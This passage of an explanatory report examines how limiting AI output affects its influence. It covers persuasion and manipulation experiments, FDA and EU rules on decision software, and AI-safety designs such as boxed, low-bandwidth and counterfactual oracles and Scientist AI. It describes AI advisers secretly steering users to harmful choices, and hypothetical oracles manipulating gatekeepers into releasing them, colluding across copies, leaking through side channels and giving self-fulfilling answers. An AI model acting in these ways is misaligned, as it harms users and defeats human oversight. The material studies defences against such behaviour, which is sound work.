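|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT, without an argument | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
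| Moral advisor, without an argument | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

The differences between advice with and without an argument could all be due to chance. The recommendation alone produced a gap of more than 50 points, so removing the argument gave people no visible protection. The experiment had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people from the view they would otherwise have held. It also can't show whether their judgements improved, because philosophers disagree about the right answer.

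People who followed ChatGPT's advice found it more plausible when it came with an argument, giving it an average rating of 4.31 out of 6, compared with 3.49 without one. But the argument did not make people more likely to follow the advice. Asking users how convincing they find an AI's advice could therefore be a poor way to measure its influence.

In *Justification optional* (2026), Krügel and colleagues suggest that people followed the advice because it offered an easy way out of a difficult choice. If so, bare advice may influence people less when they already have a firm opinion or know more about the subject. The researchers tested only one hypothetical dilemma, with short arguments that ChatGPT wrote in December 2022.

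### Conversations and fixed messages

In a conversation, an AI can respond to a person's objections and keep adding new arguments. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much this increases its influence. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, AI models tried to persuade people to agree with a political statement. Some participants had a conversation with a model, which lasted nine minutes on average, while others read a single 200-word message. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group.

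Conversations with GPT-4o shifted opinions by about 10 percentage points, 2.9 points more than its fixed message did. For GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.6 points. The fixed messages therefore had about two thirds of the effect of a conversation. One month after people talked to GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the original change remained.

The number of factual claims an AI made was the best predictor of how persuasive it was. Models told to use facts and evidence shifted opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional claim was associated with an increase of about 0.3 points. Giving the AI personal information about the user added only about 0.4 points. Some well-known techniques, such as appealing to the user's moral values, worked less well than the simple instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

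More persuasive models and instructions also tended to produce less accurate claims. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made claims that were 62% accurate when its instructions emphasised information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But false claims do not seem to have been more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told another model to invent facts, it made more inaccurate claims without becoming more persuasive.

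### Shorter and slower replies

If an AI persuades people by making many claims, shorter replies should reduce its influence. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which also compared AI with elite competitive debaters. They limited one group of AIs to about the same reply length and writing speed as the debaters. The table compares these AIs with unrestricted ones and with debaters who had practised against the AI.

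| | Unrestricted AI | Restricted AI | Coached debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average words per reply | 294 | 55 | 59 |
| Average delay before a reply | Under 1 second | 92 seconds | 110 seconds |
| Shift in opinion, in percentage points | About 14 | Just under 10 | Just under 10 |

The restrictions reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and removed its advantage over the debaters. The restricted AI made about 12 checkable claims in each conversation, compared with about 37 for the unrestricted one. Both exchanged the same number of messages with people, so the number of messages does not explain the difference. The experiment changed both length and speed, so it can't show which mattered more.

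Across the groups in this study, the number of claims again correlated closely with persuasiveness. It may not fully explain persuasiveness, because the coached debaters appear to have made only about five claims per conversation and were still as persuasive as the restricted AI.

These restrictions were much milder than coarse output, since the AI could still choose among a vast number of 55-word replies. The results show that a substantial cut in length leaves most of an AI's influence in place, but not what would happen if the AI could choose only from a short list of answers.

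The study also casts doubt on whether people can use reasons to catch errors in political conversations. People were hardly more likely to suspect an AI or person of making things up when more of the claims were inaccurate (the correlation was 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Unlike participants who could reread a book review, these people had little to check the claims against.

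Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could influence behaviour as well as opinions. In another experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Compared with a chat about something else, talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what each donation would achieve.

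Among people who answered a follow-up survey five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A limit on conversation may therefore matter most when people make a decision right after the conversation, or when they talk to the same AI repeatedly. Neither the opinion experiments nor the donation experiment had a correct answer, so they measured how much people were influenced but not whether they made better decisions.

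### Advisers with hidden incentives

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical financial or emotional problems, such as which product to buy or how to handle a conflict. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI.

One group talked to a neutral AI whose goal was to help them. A second group talked to an AI with a hidden incentive to steer them towards a harmful option. A third group talked to an AI with a hidden incentive and a list of psychological tactics, such as creating urgency or making the user feel guilty.

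| AI adviser | Financial: switched to a harmful option | Financial: switched to the best option | Emotional: switched to a harmful option | Emotional: switched to the best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden incentive | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden incentive and tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The hidden incentive increased harmful switches by 33 percentage points in financial decisions and by 30 points in emotional ones. In the paper's abstract, the financial figures are 35.8% with the neutral AI and 62.3% with the hidden incentive, which would make the increase about 27 points. By either set of figures, the AI had more influence and people made worse decisions.

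The list of tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices, so banning particular manipulative phrases might achieve little. Most people also found the manipulative AIs helpful. In the financial problems, 87% of those who talked to the AI with only a hidden incentive rated it helpful, compared with 98% for the neutral AI.

The wording did make some people suspicious. In the financial problems, 13% of people mentioned, without prompting, signs of an ulterior motive in the AI that had only a hidden incentive, and 29% did so when the AI also had the list of tactics. Nobody suspected the neutral AI in these problems.

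A system that could only name one of the four options could not create urgency or invent facts about a product, but it could still name the harmful option its developers preferred. Users would also no longer see the wording that made some of them suspicious. Sabour and colleagues did not test such a system, so it is unclear how much of the harm came from the conversation and how much from the recommendation. In the trolley experiment, a single sentence of advice swayed many people.

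## Output form as a regulatory test

In the United States, the form of an answer can affect whether software for doctors counts as a medical device. In 2022, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided that software offering a list of options could be exempt from device regulation, but software giving a single recommendation or a risk score could not. One of its reasons was automation bias, for which it cited only a 2004 conference paper. Critics of the decision argued mainly about the law and the lack of reported harm. The FDA relaxed its position in January 2026.

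### Four conditions for exemption

In December 2016, Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists four conditions that exempt software must meet:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
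3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these conditions may need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale. The third and fourth conditions express the idea that software should support a clinician's judgement, not replace it. Neither mentions lists, scores or single answers. The rule about output form came from the FDA's interpretation of the third condition. The law firm Covington thinks the FDA relied heavily on the word "recommendations" being plural.

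### The 2022 guidance

The FDA published this interpretation in September 2022. Innolitics' *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022), a transcript of the 2022 text despite its title, shows that a list of treatments could meet the third condition, even if the software ranked them, but a specific diagnosis or treatment could not. The FDA also counted risk scores and statements that a patient "may exhibit signs" of a disease as specific outputs.

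The FDA reasoned that when software gives a single answer, doctors may be more likely to accept it without considering other information (automation bias). It also excluded software for time-critical decisions, because it thought urgency carried a similar risk.

This rule depended on whether the software left the doctor with a choice, not on how coarse its output was. The FDA excluded both a single recommended drug, which is very coarse, and a 17% risk of a heart attack, which is an exact score. It accepted ranked lists, although people tend to favour the options near the top.

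Some of the FDA's examples of exempt software give doctors a narrow choice. One program works out which class of allergy drug is likely to help a patient most, then lists the drugs in that class, so the doctor picks a drug from a class the program has already picked. Another tells doctors that they have ordered a duplicate test and gives a single recommendation, to cancel it.

A list was also not enough by itself. Software that ranks possible diagnoses from a medical image fails the first condition, so a tool that suggests skin diagnoses from photographs would remain a device however it presented them. A ranked list of depression treatments fails the fourth condition if the doctor can't read the full reports of the studies behind it. Software that advises patients instead of professionals does not qualify.

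### What the FDA changed in 2026

The FDA issued a revised version on 6 January 2026 and made a minor correction on 29 January. The table compares how the FDA treats several kinds of software under the earlier and revised versions. It assumes that the software meets the other conditions unless its description shows otherwise.

| What the software shows a doctor | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
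| List of treatments, ranked or unranked | Exempt | Exempt |
| One recommended antibiotic | Regulated | Rules not enforced if no other option is clinically appropriate |
| Long-term risk of heart disease or stroke, from ordinary patient data | Regulated | Rules not enforced |
| Risk of such an event in the next 24 hours | Regulated | Regulated |
| Sepsis alarm | Regulated | Regulated |
| Ranked list of diagnoses from a medical image | Regulated | Regulated |

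The FDA calls its new approach to single recommendations "enforcement discretion", meaning it does not intend to enforce medical device rules against this software. Two FDA officials confirmed in a March 2026 webinar that the software still fails the third condition (Faruq and Deoras, 2026, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*). The FDA could therefore change its policy without a change in the law. In *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software*, Danzis and Dworkin (2026) advise companies to consider this before building products around the exception.

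The exception could be broad. One of the FDA's examples is a program that assigns each patient with chronic back pain to a single course of care, such as conservative treatment or referral to a surgeon. Both courses are appropriate for some patients, so the FDA must mean that only one is appropriate for each patient. But most programs that recommend one treatment do so because they rate it best for that patient. The FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so developers have to decide when to mention a second option.

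The FDA also deleted the sentence that excluded risk scores. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA did not say risk scores could meet the third condition, but included several in its examples of enforcement discretion. One of these programs estimates a patient's risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. The FDA doesn't say where it draws the line between such forecasts and a 24-hour forecast, which it still regulates. Risk scores are an odd fit for an exception about having only one appropriate option, because a 17% risk does not correspond to any option.

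The third change concerns automation bias. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the new text, shows that the FDA moved its discussion of this bias from the third condition to the fourth, on independent review. The FDA still warns that urgency makes automation bias worse and still considers how automated the software is, but it dropped the claim that a single answer may cause more automation bias than a list.

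The FDA now relies more on doctors to check the software's reasoning. It recommends that developers describe the software's method, data and test results in plain language, and that the software alert the doctor to missing patient information. It also warns against giving doctors too much information at once. These measures may be a weak safeguard, since Bansal and colleagues found that explanations often made people more likely to follow an AI's answers, whether right or wrong.

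### Artificial options and deference to single answers

Critics of the 2022 guidance said it forced developers to "engineer artificial choice", as Danzis and Dworkin put it, even when clinical guidelines pointed to one treatment. The physician Arthur Lazarus writes that developers did add options in response, though he gives no examples or figures (*FDA loosens AI oversight*, 2026).

In February 2023, the Clinical Decision Support Coalition, whose members include software developers, healthcare providers and patient groups, petitioned the FDA to withdraw the guidance. Fox's *CDS Coalition requests FDA rescind final decision support guidance* reports that the coalition wanted the FDA to make clear that software may recommend a single diagnosis or treatment. The coalition had long argued for a different test, described in Al-Faruque's *Industry group petitions FDA to withdraw CDS guidance*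 (2023), that would exempt software if doctors could see how it reached its recommendation and form their own conclusions. But some developers welcomed the 2022 guidance. MedTech Dive reports that Bayesian Health, which makes sepsis-detection software, and the Mayo Clinic found its clarity helpful.

Adding an option does harm when it causes more mistakes than it prevents. Suppose software recommends the right antibiotic for 95 of 100 patients, and doctors who see only that recommendation always follow it. If the software adds a second antibiotic, and doctors wrongly choose it for 2% of those 95 patients, about two patients get the wrong drug. To make up for this, the second option would have to prevent about two of the five mistakes doctors would otherwise make. This is unlikely if the developer added it only to satisfy the FDA.

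If the software were right for only 70 of the 100 patients, the same 2% would amount to 1.4 mistakes, and to offset them the list would need to prevent fewer than 5% of the software's 30 errors. A list is therefore easier to justify when software is often wrong. The 2026 exception fits this reasoning if developers use it only when the evidence clearly favours one option.

The case for the 2022 rule is that doctors may defer to a single answer even when it is wrong. Lazarus supports allowing single recommendations but doubts that busy doctors will read the explanations behind them, especially when an answer looks reasonable. He also fears commercial pressure will lead developers to interpret "clinically appropriate" generously. Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has sometimes been too cautious about low-risk software, but they warn risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients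 if nobody has properly validated them.

The undefined exception matters more if the software serves its developer's interests. A company that sells one of two equally suitable antibiotics has a reason to conclude that only its own is appropriate and to leave out the other. Under the 2022 rule, its software would have needed to show more than one option to avoid regulation, but the company could still have put its own drug first or paired it with a poor alternative. Under both versions, the doctor should be able to see the basis for the recommendation. The 2026 version also requires software to draw on well-understood and accepted sources, which makes an unsupported preference harder to defend.

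### The evidence about output form

The 2022 guidance cited one source for its claim about single answers, a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings on automation bias in time-critical decision support. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* notes that the 2026 guidance still cites only this paper on automation bias.

In an April 2024 letter published by the Senate HELP Committee (2024), Senator Bill Cassidy asked the FDA what evidence on automation bias it had reviewed and whether it had any reports of patient harm. He complained that the FDA had raised no specific safety concerns to justify its rules. The coalition had similarly argued that the FDA's own records showed no public health problem.

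A lack of reported harm is weak evidence that single answers are safe. A doctor who follows a wrong recommendation may never discover the mistake, or may not blame the software. The lack of reports also doesn't show whether a list would have led to a better decision.

Experiments on AI advice do not settle the question either. Cresswell and colleagues' trial of answer sets had no group that saw only the AI's top answer. Adam and colleagues found that recommendations influenced clinicians more than flags did, but the 2022 guidance excluded both specific recommendations and statements that a patient might have a disease.

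A more direct test would give doctors advice from the same software in three forms: one recommendation, a list of real alternatives, and a list with artificial options. It would need to include cases where the software's first choice was wrong. If the FDA was right in 2022, its new policy will increase the influence of single answers, which could make doctors' decisions better or worse.

### European law

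Under European law, how people use an output matters more than its form. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. In the SCHUFA case (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether a credit score could itself be such a decision.

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Someone who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for information about their score. SCHUFA explained its method only in general terms and argued that it merely supplied information, while lenders made the decisions. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse a loan.

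The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. Otherwise, the law could leave applicants unable to find out how their score was calculated, because the lender would not know and SCHUFA would have no duty to tell them.

Replacing the score with "yes" or "no" would probably not have helped SCHUFA, because a lender can draw just as strongly on a coarse answer. Testing how strongly a decision-maker draws on the output tracks influence more closely than the FDA's 2022 rule did, but influence is harder to establish, because even a high acceptance rate like VioGén's does not prove that users deferred to the system.

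Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it. The article does not require any particular form of output, so a developer could use a score, a list or a yes-or-no answer.

A written warning was ineffective in the COMPAS experiment, which suggests that awareness may not be enough to prevent over-reliance. A developer could also test several forms of output and choose the one that best helps people catch errors, but Article 14 does not explicitly require this.

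As adopted in 2024, the AI Act would apply Article 14 to uses such as credit scoring from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, so the original dates may no longer hold.

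## Question-answering AIs limited to a few permitted answers

The FDA's rules on output form address doctors who defer too readily to honest software. AI safety researchers have proposed much stricter limits for powerful systems that might try to manipulate their users. One proposal is an oracle, or question-answering AI, that can choose only from a short list of permitted answers. This reduces the system's influence because it cannot send a long, persuasive message. It does not help if a permitted answer is harmful, if several answers combine into a harmful message, or if giving an answer makes it come true. The case for these designs is almost entirely theoretical, so it explains how influence could fall but does not establish whether people would make better decisions.

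### From sealed boxes to oracles

AI boxing is the proposal to confine a powerful AI so that it can affect the world only through its answers. Researchers call an AI that only answers questions an oracle, a name that LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle is not necessarily boxed, since it could in principle have an internet connection and not use it. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, notes that people often assume oracles are boxed.

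*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analysed ways to control an oracle. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, summarises many of them. Some are physical, such as a cage that blocks radio signals, a concrete bunker, and a ban on moving parts that the system could control. The companion paper recommends crude barriers over clever ones, because an AI might hack an advanced lock with a blinking light but could not break down a wall.

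Physical barriers don't stop an AI from influencing people through its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* describes informal role-plays in which the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and talked three of five human gatekeepers into releasing him.

The companion paper therefore suggests allowing only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", so that the system would need much longer to manipulate anyone. It warns that the risk grows with the number of questions and the number of possible answers to each. Allowing fewer answers can mean that users ask more questions. A percentage such as 62.4% has about 1,000 possible values, so a user who wanted the same detail from three-way answers would need seven questions, which allow 2,187 combinations of answers. The paper also warns that even such short answers could push people's decisions in a direction the system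 favours.

The paper's main argument for oracles is that safety is easier to define for them than for AIs that act on their own. People with opposing political views would want to give an autonomous AI different values, but they could all agree that an oracle should stay confined and answer accurately. The paper still concludes that confinement alone would not make a superintelligent system safe.

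### The low-bandwidth oracle

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke developed the short list of answers into a formal design. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it receives the highest possible reward if it escapes, and that at least one message would eventually lead someone to release it. Under these assumptions, an oracle that could send any message would send one that leads to its release, whatever the question. The assumptions are deliberately pessimistic because nobody knows how easily a very intelligent system could manipulate people, and a design that works in the worst case should also work in easier ones.

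A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose its answers from a list, from which its designers have removed anything that might lead to its release. The simplest list contains only "yes" and "no". The system would still gain the most by escaping, but none of the listed answers would let it escape, so it does best by answering well.

For questions that need more varied answers, designers may not be able to inspect every possible message. They can instead estimate the length of the shortest message that could be dangerous and allow only shorter ones. For example, if they think a dangerous message would need at least six bits, they could allow the 32 messages that are exactly five bits long.

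The oracle must also have no reward to gain beyond the current question. Otherwise, it might give up some reward now to send the first part of a message spread over several answers. Each answer would be safe alone, but together they could persuade someone to release the oracle.

Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. The list *L* contains the companies, and the oracle names one of them, *o*. The users act on the answer as they like, wait a week, and then give the reward

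$$R(o) = \frac{|L| - r(o)}{|L| - 1},$$

where |*L*| is the number of companies and *r*(*o*) is the chosen company's rank by performance. With 32 companies, the oracle receives 1 for naming the best performer, about 0.97 for the second best, and 0 for the worst.

An oracle's reward can depend on later events, but some questions need a human judge. To find out which research project is most likely to succeed, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest funding both the oracle's choice and a random one, then rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice turns out. They allow the comparison to be entirely subjective. The oracle could then gain by choosing a project that will impress the judges over one that will achieve more, and it would need only a single permitted answer to do so.

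### Answers that make themselves true

A short answer can have a large effect if it changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this month, and the public asks a trusted oracle whether it will fail. If the oracle says "no", the chance stays at 2%, so the answer is right 98% of the time. If the oracle says "yes", customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails 99% of the time. An oracle rewarded for being right would therefore say "yes" and probably destroy a sound bank, yet a later check of its record would show almost perfect accuracy.

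Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend questions whose outcome does not depend on the answer, or whose best answer stays the same when people hear it. They call the second condition "top answer preserving". If the list includes a blank answer, ∅, the condition is

$$\underset{o' \in L}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}(R(o') \mid o = \emptyset) = \underset{o' \in L}{\arg\max}\; \mathbb{E}(R(o')).$$

The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side is the answer that scores best when the oracle gives it. The bank question fails the condition because "no" is the best answer if the oracle stays silent, but "yes" scores higher when people hear it. A question about which of five towns will get the most rain tomorrow meets the condition because the forecast doesn't affect the rain.

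Whether the stock question meets the condition depends on how strongly investors react. Suppose three companies' shares would rise by 5%, 3% and 1% if the oracle said nothing, and that naming a company makes its shares rise further. The table shows the reward for naming each one.

| Company named | Naming adds nothing | Naming adds 1 point | Naming adds 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, expected to rise 5% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
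| B, expected to rise 3% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| C, expected to rise 1% | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

If naming a company adds one point, A remains the only best answer. If it adds three points, B would rise by 6% if named and overtake A, so the oracle earns the full reward for naming either company. Any slight bias could then decide which one benefits.

Users therefore have to predict how people will react before they can tell whether a question is suitable. The reaction may also change over time. Investors might ignore a new oracle but rush to follow one with a long record of success, so a question that was suitable at first could later become unsuitable.

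### Safe answers that are dangerous together

Suppose the designers trust only five-bit messages, which allow 32 answers, but have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first five bits of the answer and a second oracle for the last five. The designers would have approved 32 messages for each oracle, but none of the 1,024 (32 × 32) possible pairs. If one of these pairs would lead to the release of both oracles, each could send its half, and both would gain.

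Armstrong and O'Rourke's solution is to check the first oracle's answer, then reward that oracle and shut it down before asking the second. The first oracle gains nothing from what happens afterwards. This works only if people can check each part of the answer separately. To find a faulty part in a machine with 1,024 parts, engineers could ask the first oracle which of 32 sections contains the fault and test that section before asking the second oracle for the exact part. They could not find a ten-bit password this way, because entering half a password fails whether or not that half is correct.

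Checking the first answer removes that oracle's motive to cooperate, but one of the second oracle's 32 messages might still happen to form a dangerous pair with an honest first answer. The designers would therefore need to approve the second list again in light of the first answer. This becomes impractical for a long series of questions, because the number of possible sequences grows quickly.

*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests another safeguard, which is to ask several oracles the same question without letting them communicate. A lie then succeeds only if they all tell it, which is less likely if their designs and aims differ. Limiting answers to "yes" and "no" weakens this check, because two oracles that both lie about a factual question must then give the same answer.

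### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the counterfactual oracle, removes the motive for manipulation and doesn't limit the length of its answers. On a small random share of questions, say 1%, the answer goes to an automatic checker and nobody ever reads it. They call this an erasure. Once the real outcome is known, the checker rewards the oracle for accuracy. On all other questions, the oracle receives no reward, and people read its answer only after it has shut down.

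If *F* is the quantity to predict and *o* is the oracle's answer, the reward can be

$$R = -I_E\,(F-o)^2,$$

where *I<sub>E</sub>* is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 otherwise. The oracle does best by giving the average value it expects *F* to take if nobody reads the answer. A manipulative message cannot earn a higher reward, because the reward depends on the answer only when no person sees it. For the bank, a counterfactual oracle would say "no", since an unread answer cannot start a rush of withdrawals.

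Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design in a simulation with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When a forecast was public, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if the network publicly forecast 6. With training, the network's error fell to zero for hidden forecasts but not for public ones.

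The only correct public forecast for this company was 10.5, because publishing it would have raised the company's profit to 10.5. The counterfactual design reduced the oracle's influence on the company, but the oracle's public forecasts were wrong. The simulation did not include people making decisions. A forecast that assumes no one reads it could still be useful to someone who wants to know what will happen if they do nothing, but it could mislead an investor who needs to know what the company will actually earn.

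The oracle also learns only from erasures, so an erasure rate of 1% gives it useful feedback on about one question in 100. After an erasure, the user must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

In the comments on *Oracle paper*, Armstrong's forum post about this work, a reader suggested that the oracle should assume all its future answers will go unread too. Armstrong replied that the oracle would then base every answer on a very unlikely world, in which repeated failures had probably made the user behave strangely. If 1% of answers were erased, three erasures in a row would happen one time in a million. He preferred to make erasures rarer, although that would give the oracle less feedback.

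| | Low-bandwidth oracle | Counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| What the design restricts | The messages the oracle can send | The reward it can gain when people read its answer |
| Length of answers | Very short | Unlimited |
| Effect of self-fulfilling answers | The oracle may gain by causing an outcome | The oracle has no reason to cause one, but its public forecasts may be wrong |
| Threats that remain | Harmful permitted answers, and harmful combinations | Tampering with the checker, and persuasive answers if the oracle has a different goal |

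### Whether designers can know which answers are safe

The danger of an answer depends on the question and on what people do with the answer. "Yes" is harmless when someone asks about rain, but it could be disastrous when someone asks whether to give the AI access to the internet. Short answers can also be dangerous. A four-digit code contains only about 13 bits, but it might open a door or authorise a payment. Designers therefore need to approve both the wording of each answer and the action it will trigger.

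Arbital describes an unusually safe kind of oracle, which reports only whether a mathematical statement has a proof. A simple program could check the AI's proof and show the user a single word, so that no one sees anything the AI wrote.

For other questions, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* proposes random checks. People would ask only questions they could answer themselves, given enough time. They would thoroughly check about 1,000 of the answers, choosing which ones after the oracle has responded so that it cannot behave differently on those.

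If all 1,000 checked answers were correct, users could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of all answers were wrong. That error rate would be excellent for loan decisions, but up to about 3,000 of a million answers could still be wrong, and under Armstrong and O'Rourke's assumptions, a single dangerous one could cause serious harm. The checks would also miss harmful answers that are accurate, such as a prediction that causes a bank to fail.

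### Whether the oracle will pursue only the current reward

A commenter on *Oracle paper* objected that a counterfactual oracle could answer every question with a message designed to free it and wait until someone read one. Armstrong replied that the oracle's reward ends before that happens. Asked whether this assumed that the AI would cooperate, he said that designers give the oracle its goal, so they can limit it to one question.

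That reply works best for a system whose goal the designers write directly. Developers of modern AI systems usually choose a training reward instead, which does not guarantee what goal the system will learn. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe goal misgeneralisation, in which an AI behaves as intended during training and safety tests but has learned a different goal that shows only later. An oracle trained on one question at a time might still learn a goal that extends over many questions.

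A counterfactual oracle with such a goal could write long, persuasive answers to the 99% of questions whose answers people read. A low-bandwidth oracle with the same goal could choose only from its short list, although it could spread a message over many answers. Designers could combine the two methods by giving a counterfactual oracle a short list of permitted answers, which would limit what it could say even if its goal turned out to be wrong.

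Resetting the oracle after each question would make long plans harder but might not prevent them entirely, because identical copies could follow the same plan without memory or communication. Another commenter on Armstrong's post described a version of this problem. An oracle might reason that if it sends a harmful message, similar oracles have probably already sent one too, so one of them may already be free and able to release it before it shuts down. It might then send the message even though this could not change what the others had done. Neither the reset nor the timing of the reward rules out this reasoning.

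### Whether the answer is the only way out

A list of permitted answers restricts only the system's answers. An oracle could still convey information through the time it takes to reply or through its hardware's electrical signals. A person might also copy the system to another computer or connect it to other software. Armstrong and O'Rourke set these risks aside by assuming that the boxing is perfect.

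In *In defense of Oracle (“Tool”) AI research* (2019), Steve Byrnes suggested a simple rule that the most powerful AIs may only display pixels on a screen. He argued that outside auditors would have a better chance of verifying compliance with this rule than with a limit on an AI's impact. A commenter objected that no computer can change a pixel without also changing voltages in its circuits and the electromagnetic field around the monitor. Auditors would therefore have to decide which physical effects count as output. Byrnes later added that the post no longer reflected his thinking.

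The same commenter pointed out that nobody knows how to build an oracle that is not secretly an agent, a system that pursues goals of its own. Byrnes agreed that he had assumed a solution to this problem. The more common worry in 2025 was systems that are openly agents. Bengio and colleagues wrote that leading AI companies were increasingly focused on building AIs that plan and act by themselves. If such a system can send emails or run programs, limiting the answers it gives its user leaves most of its influence in place.

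### Training an oracle without goals

Bengio and colleagues proposed an alternative called Scientist AI, which would explain data and estimate probabilities without pursuing any goal in the world. They draw on earlier work on oracles and accept that even an honest forecast can influence the people who read it. Their system would keep no memory between questions. Users could ask how likely an event would be if the AI's answer had no effect, which is similar to what a counterfactual oracle predicts. A second copy of the system could check whether publishing the answer would cause harm, for example by influencing an election, and block the answer if so.

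The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and a partly different group developed the theory further at LawZero, a nonprofit he founded. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose to "train the AI within the box", so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences, rather than try to contain a superintelligence after it has been built.

Training would use a fixed set of data and would never reward the system for the effects of its answers. The data would distinguish between someone making a claim and the claim being true. The system could then learn to explain why people lie or seek power without learning to imitate them. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for preparing the data this way but do not provide a finished method.

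Scientist AI can give an exact probability, so its protection against manipulation comes from its training rather than from coarse output. Even if the training worked perfectly, users could still anchor on an honest "62%" or give it too much or too little weight.

The theory also has to deal with answers that make themselves true. Bengio and colleagues ask that any published probability *q* satisfy

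$$q = Q(y \mid x, \text{do}(\tilde{Q}(y \mid x)=q)).$$

Here, *Q* is the system's estimate of the probability that *y* is true given the information *x*, and the "do" term means that the system publishes *q*. The published figure must therefore match the system's estimate once the system accounts for the effect of publishing it. In the bank example, suppose publishing "2%" keeps customers calm and publishing "99%" causes a rush of withdrawals. Both figures satisfy the equation, so the system can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

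Bengio and colleagues leave the choice to separate software that follows explicit, audited rules, such as preferring the answer that leads to less harm. People could inspect these rules, but whoever wrote them would gain some of the influence that the design takes from the AI.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous system

Bengio and colleagues also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would raise the risk of a specified harm too much despite the safety checks:

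$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

Possible predictors are grouped by how far their estimates are from the ideal ones. *R*<sub>shell</sub> is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C*<sub>bad</sub> is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. If *R*<sub>shell</sub> were one in a billion and *C*<sub>bad</sub> were 1,000, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

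They expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious harm would usually require many coordinated errors. In one example, a chatbot could seriously harm 100 users only if the predictor wrongly approved 100 risky replies to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>.

Errors in a real system may not be independent. A predictor that learned to underestimate slow psychological harm might make all 10,000 errors for the same reason. The theorem does not assume independence, but Bengio and colleagues say that neither *R*<sub>shell</sub> nor *C*<sub>bad</sub> can be calculated directly in practice. They argue that both should be small, and suggest searching for dangerous predictors to test this. Their guarantee also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes caused by too little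 data or computing power.

### A yes-or-no check on other AIs

Scientist AI would produce coarse output when it acts as a guardrail, a check that approves or blocks another AI's actions. In the 2025 proposal, it estimates the chance that an action would violate any plausible reading of a safety rule, and blocks the action if that chance is above a threshold. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an AI agent proposes installing a software patch. Before the patch is installed, the predictor estimates the likely benefits and harms, and how uncertain they are.

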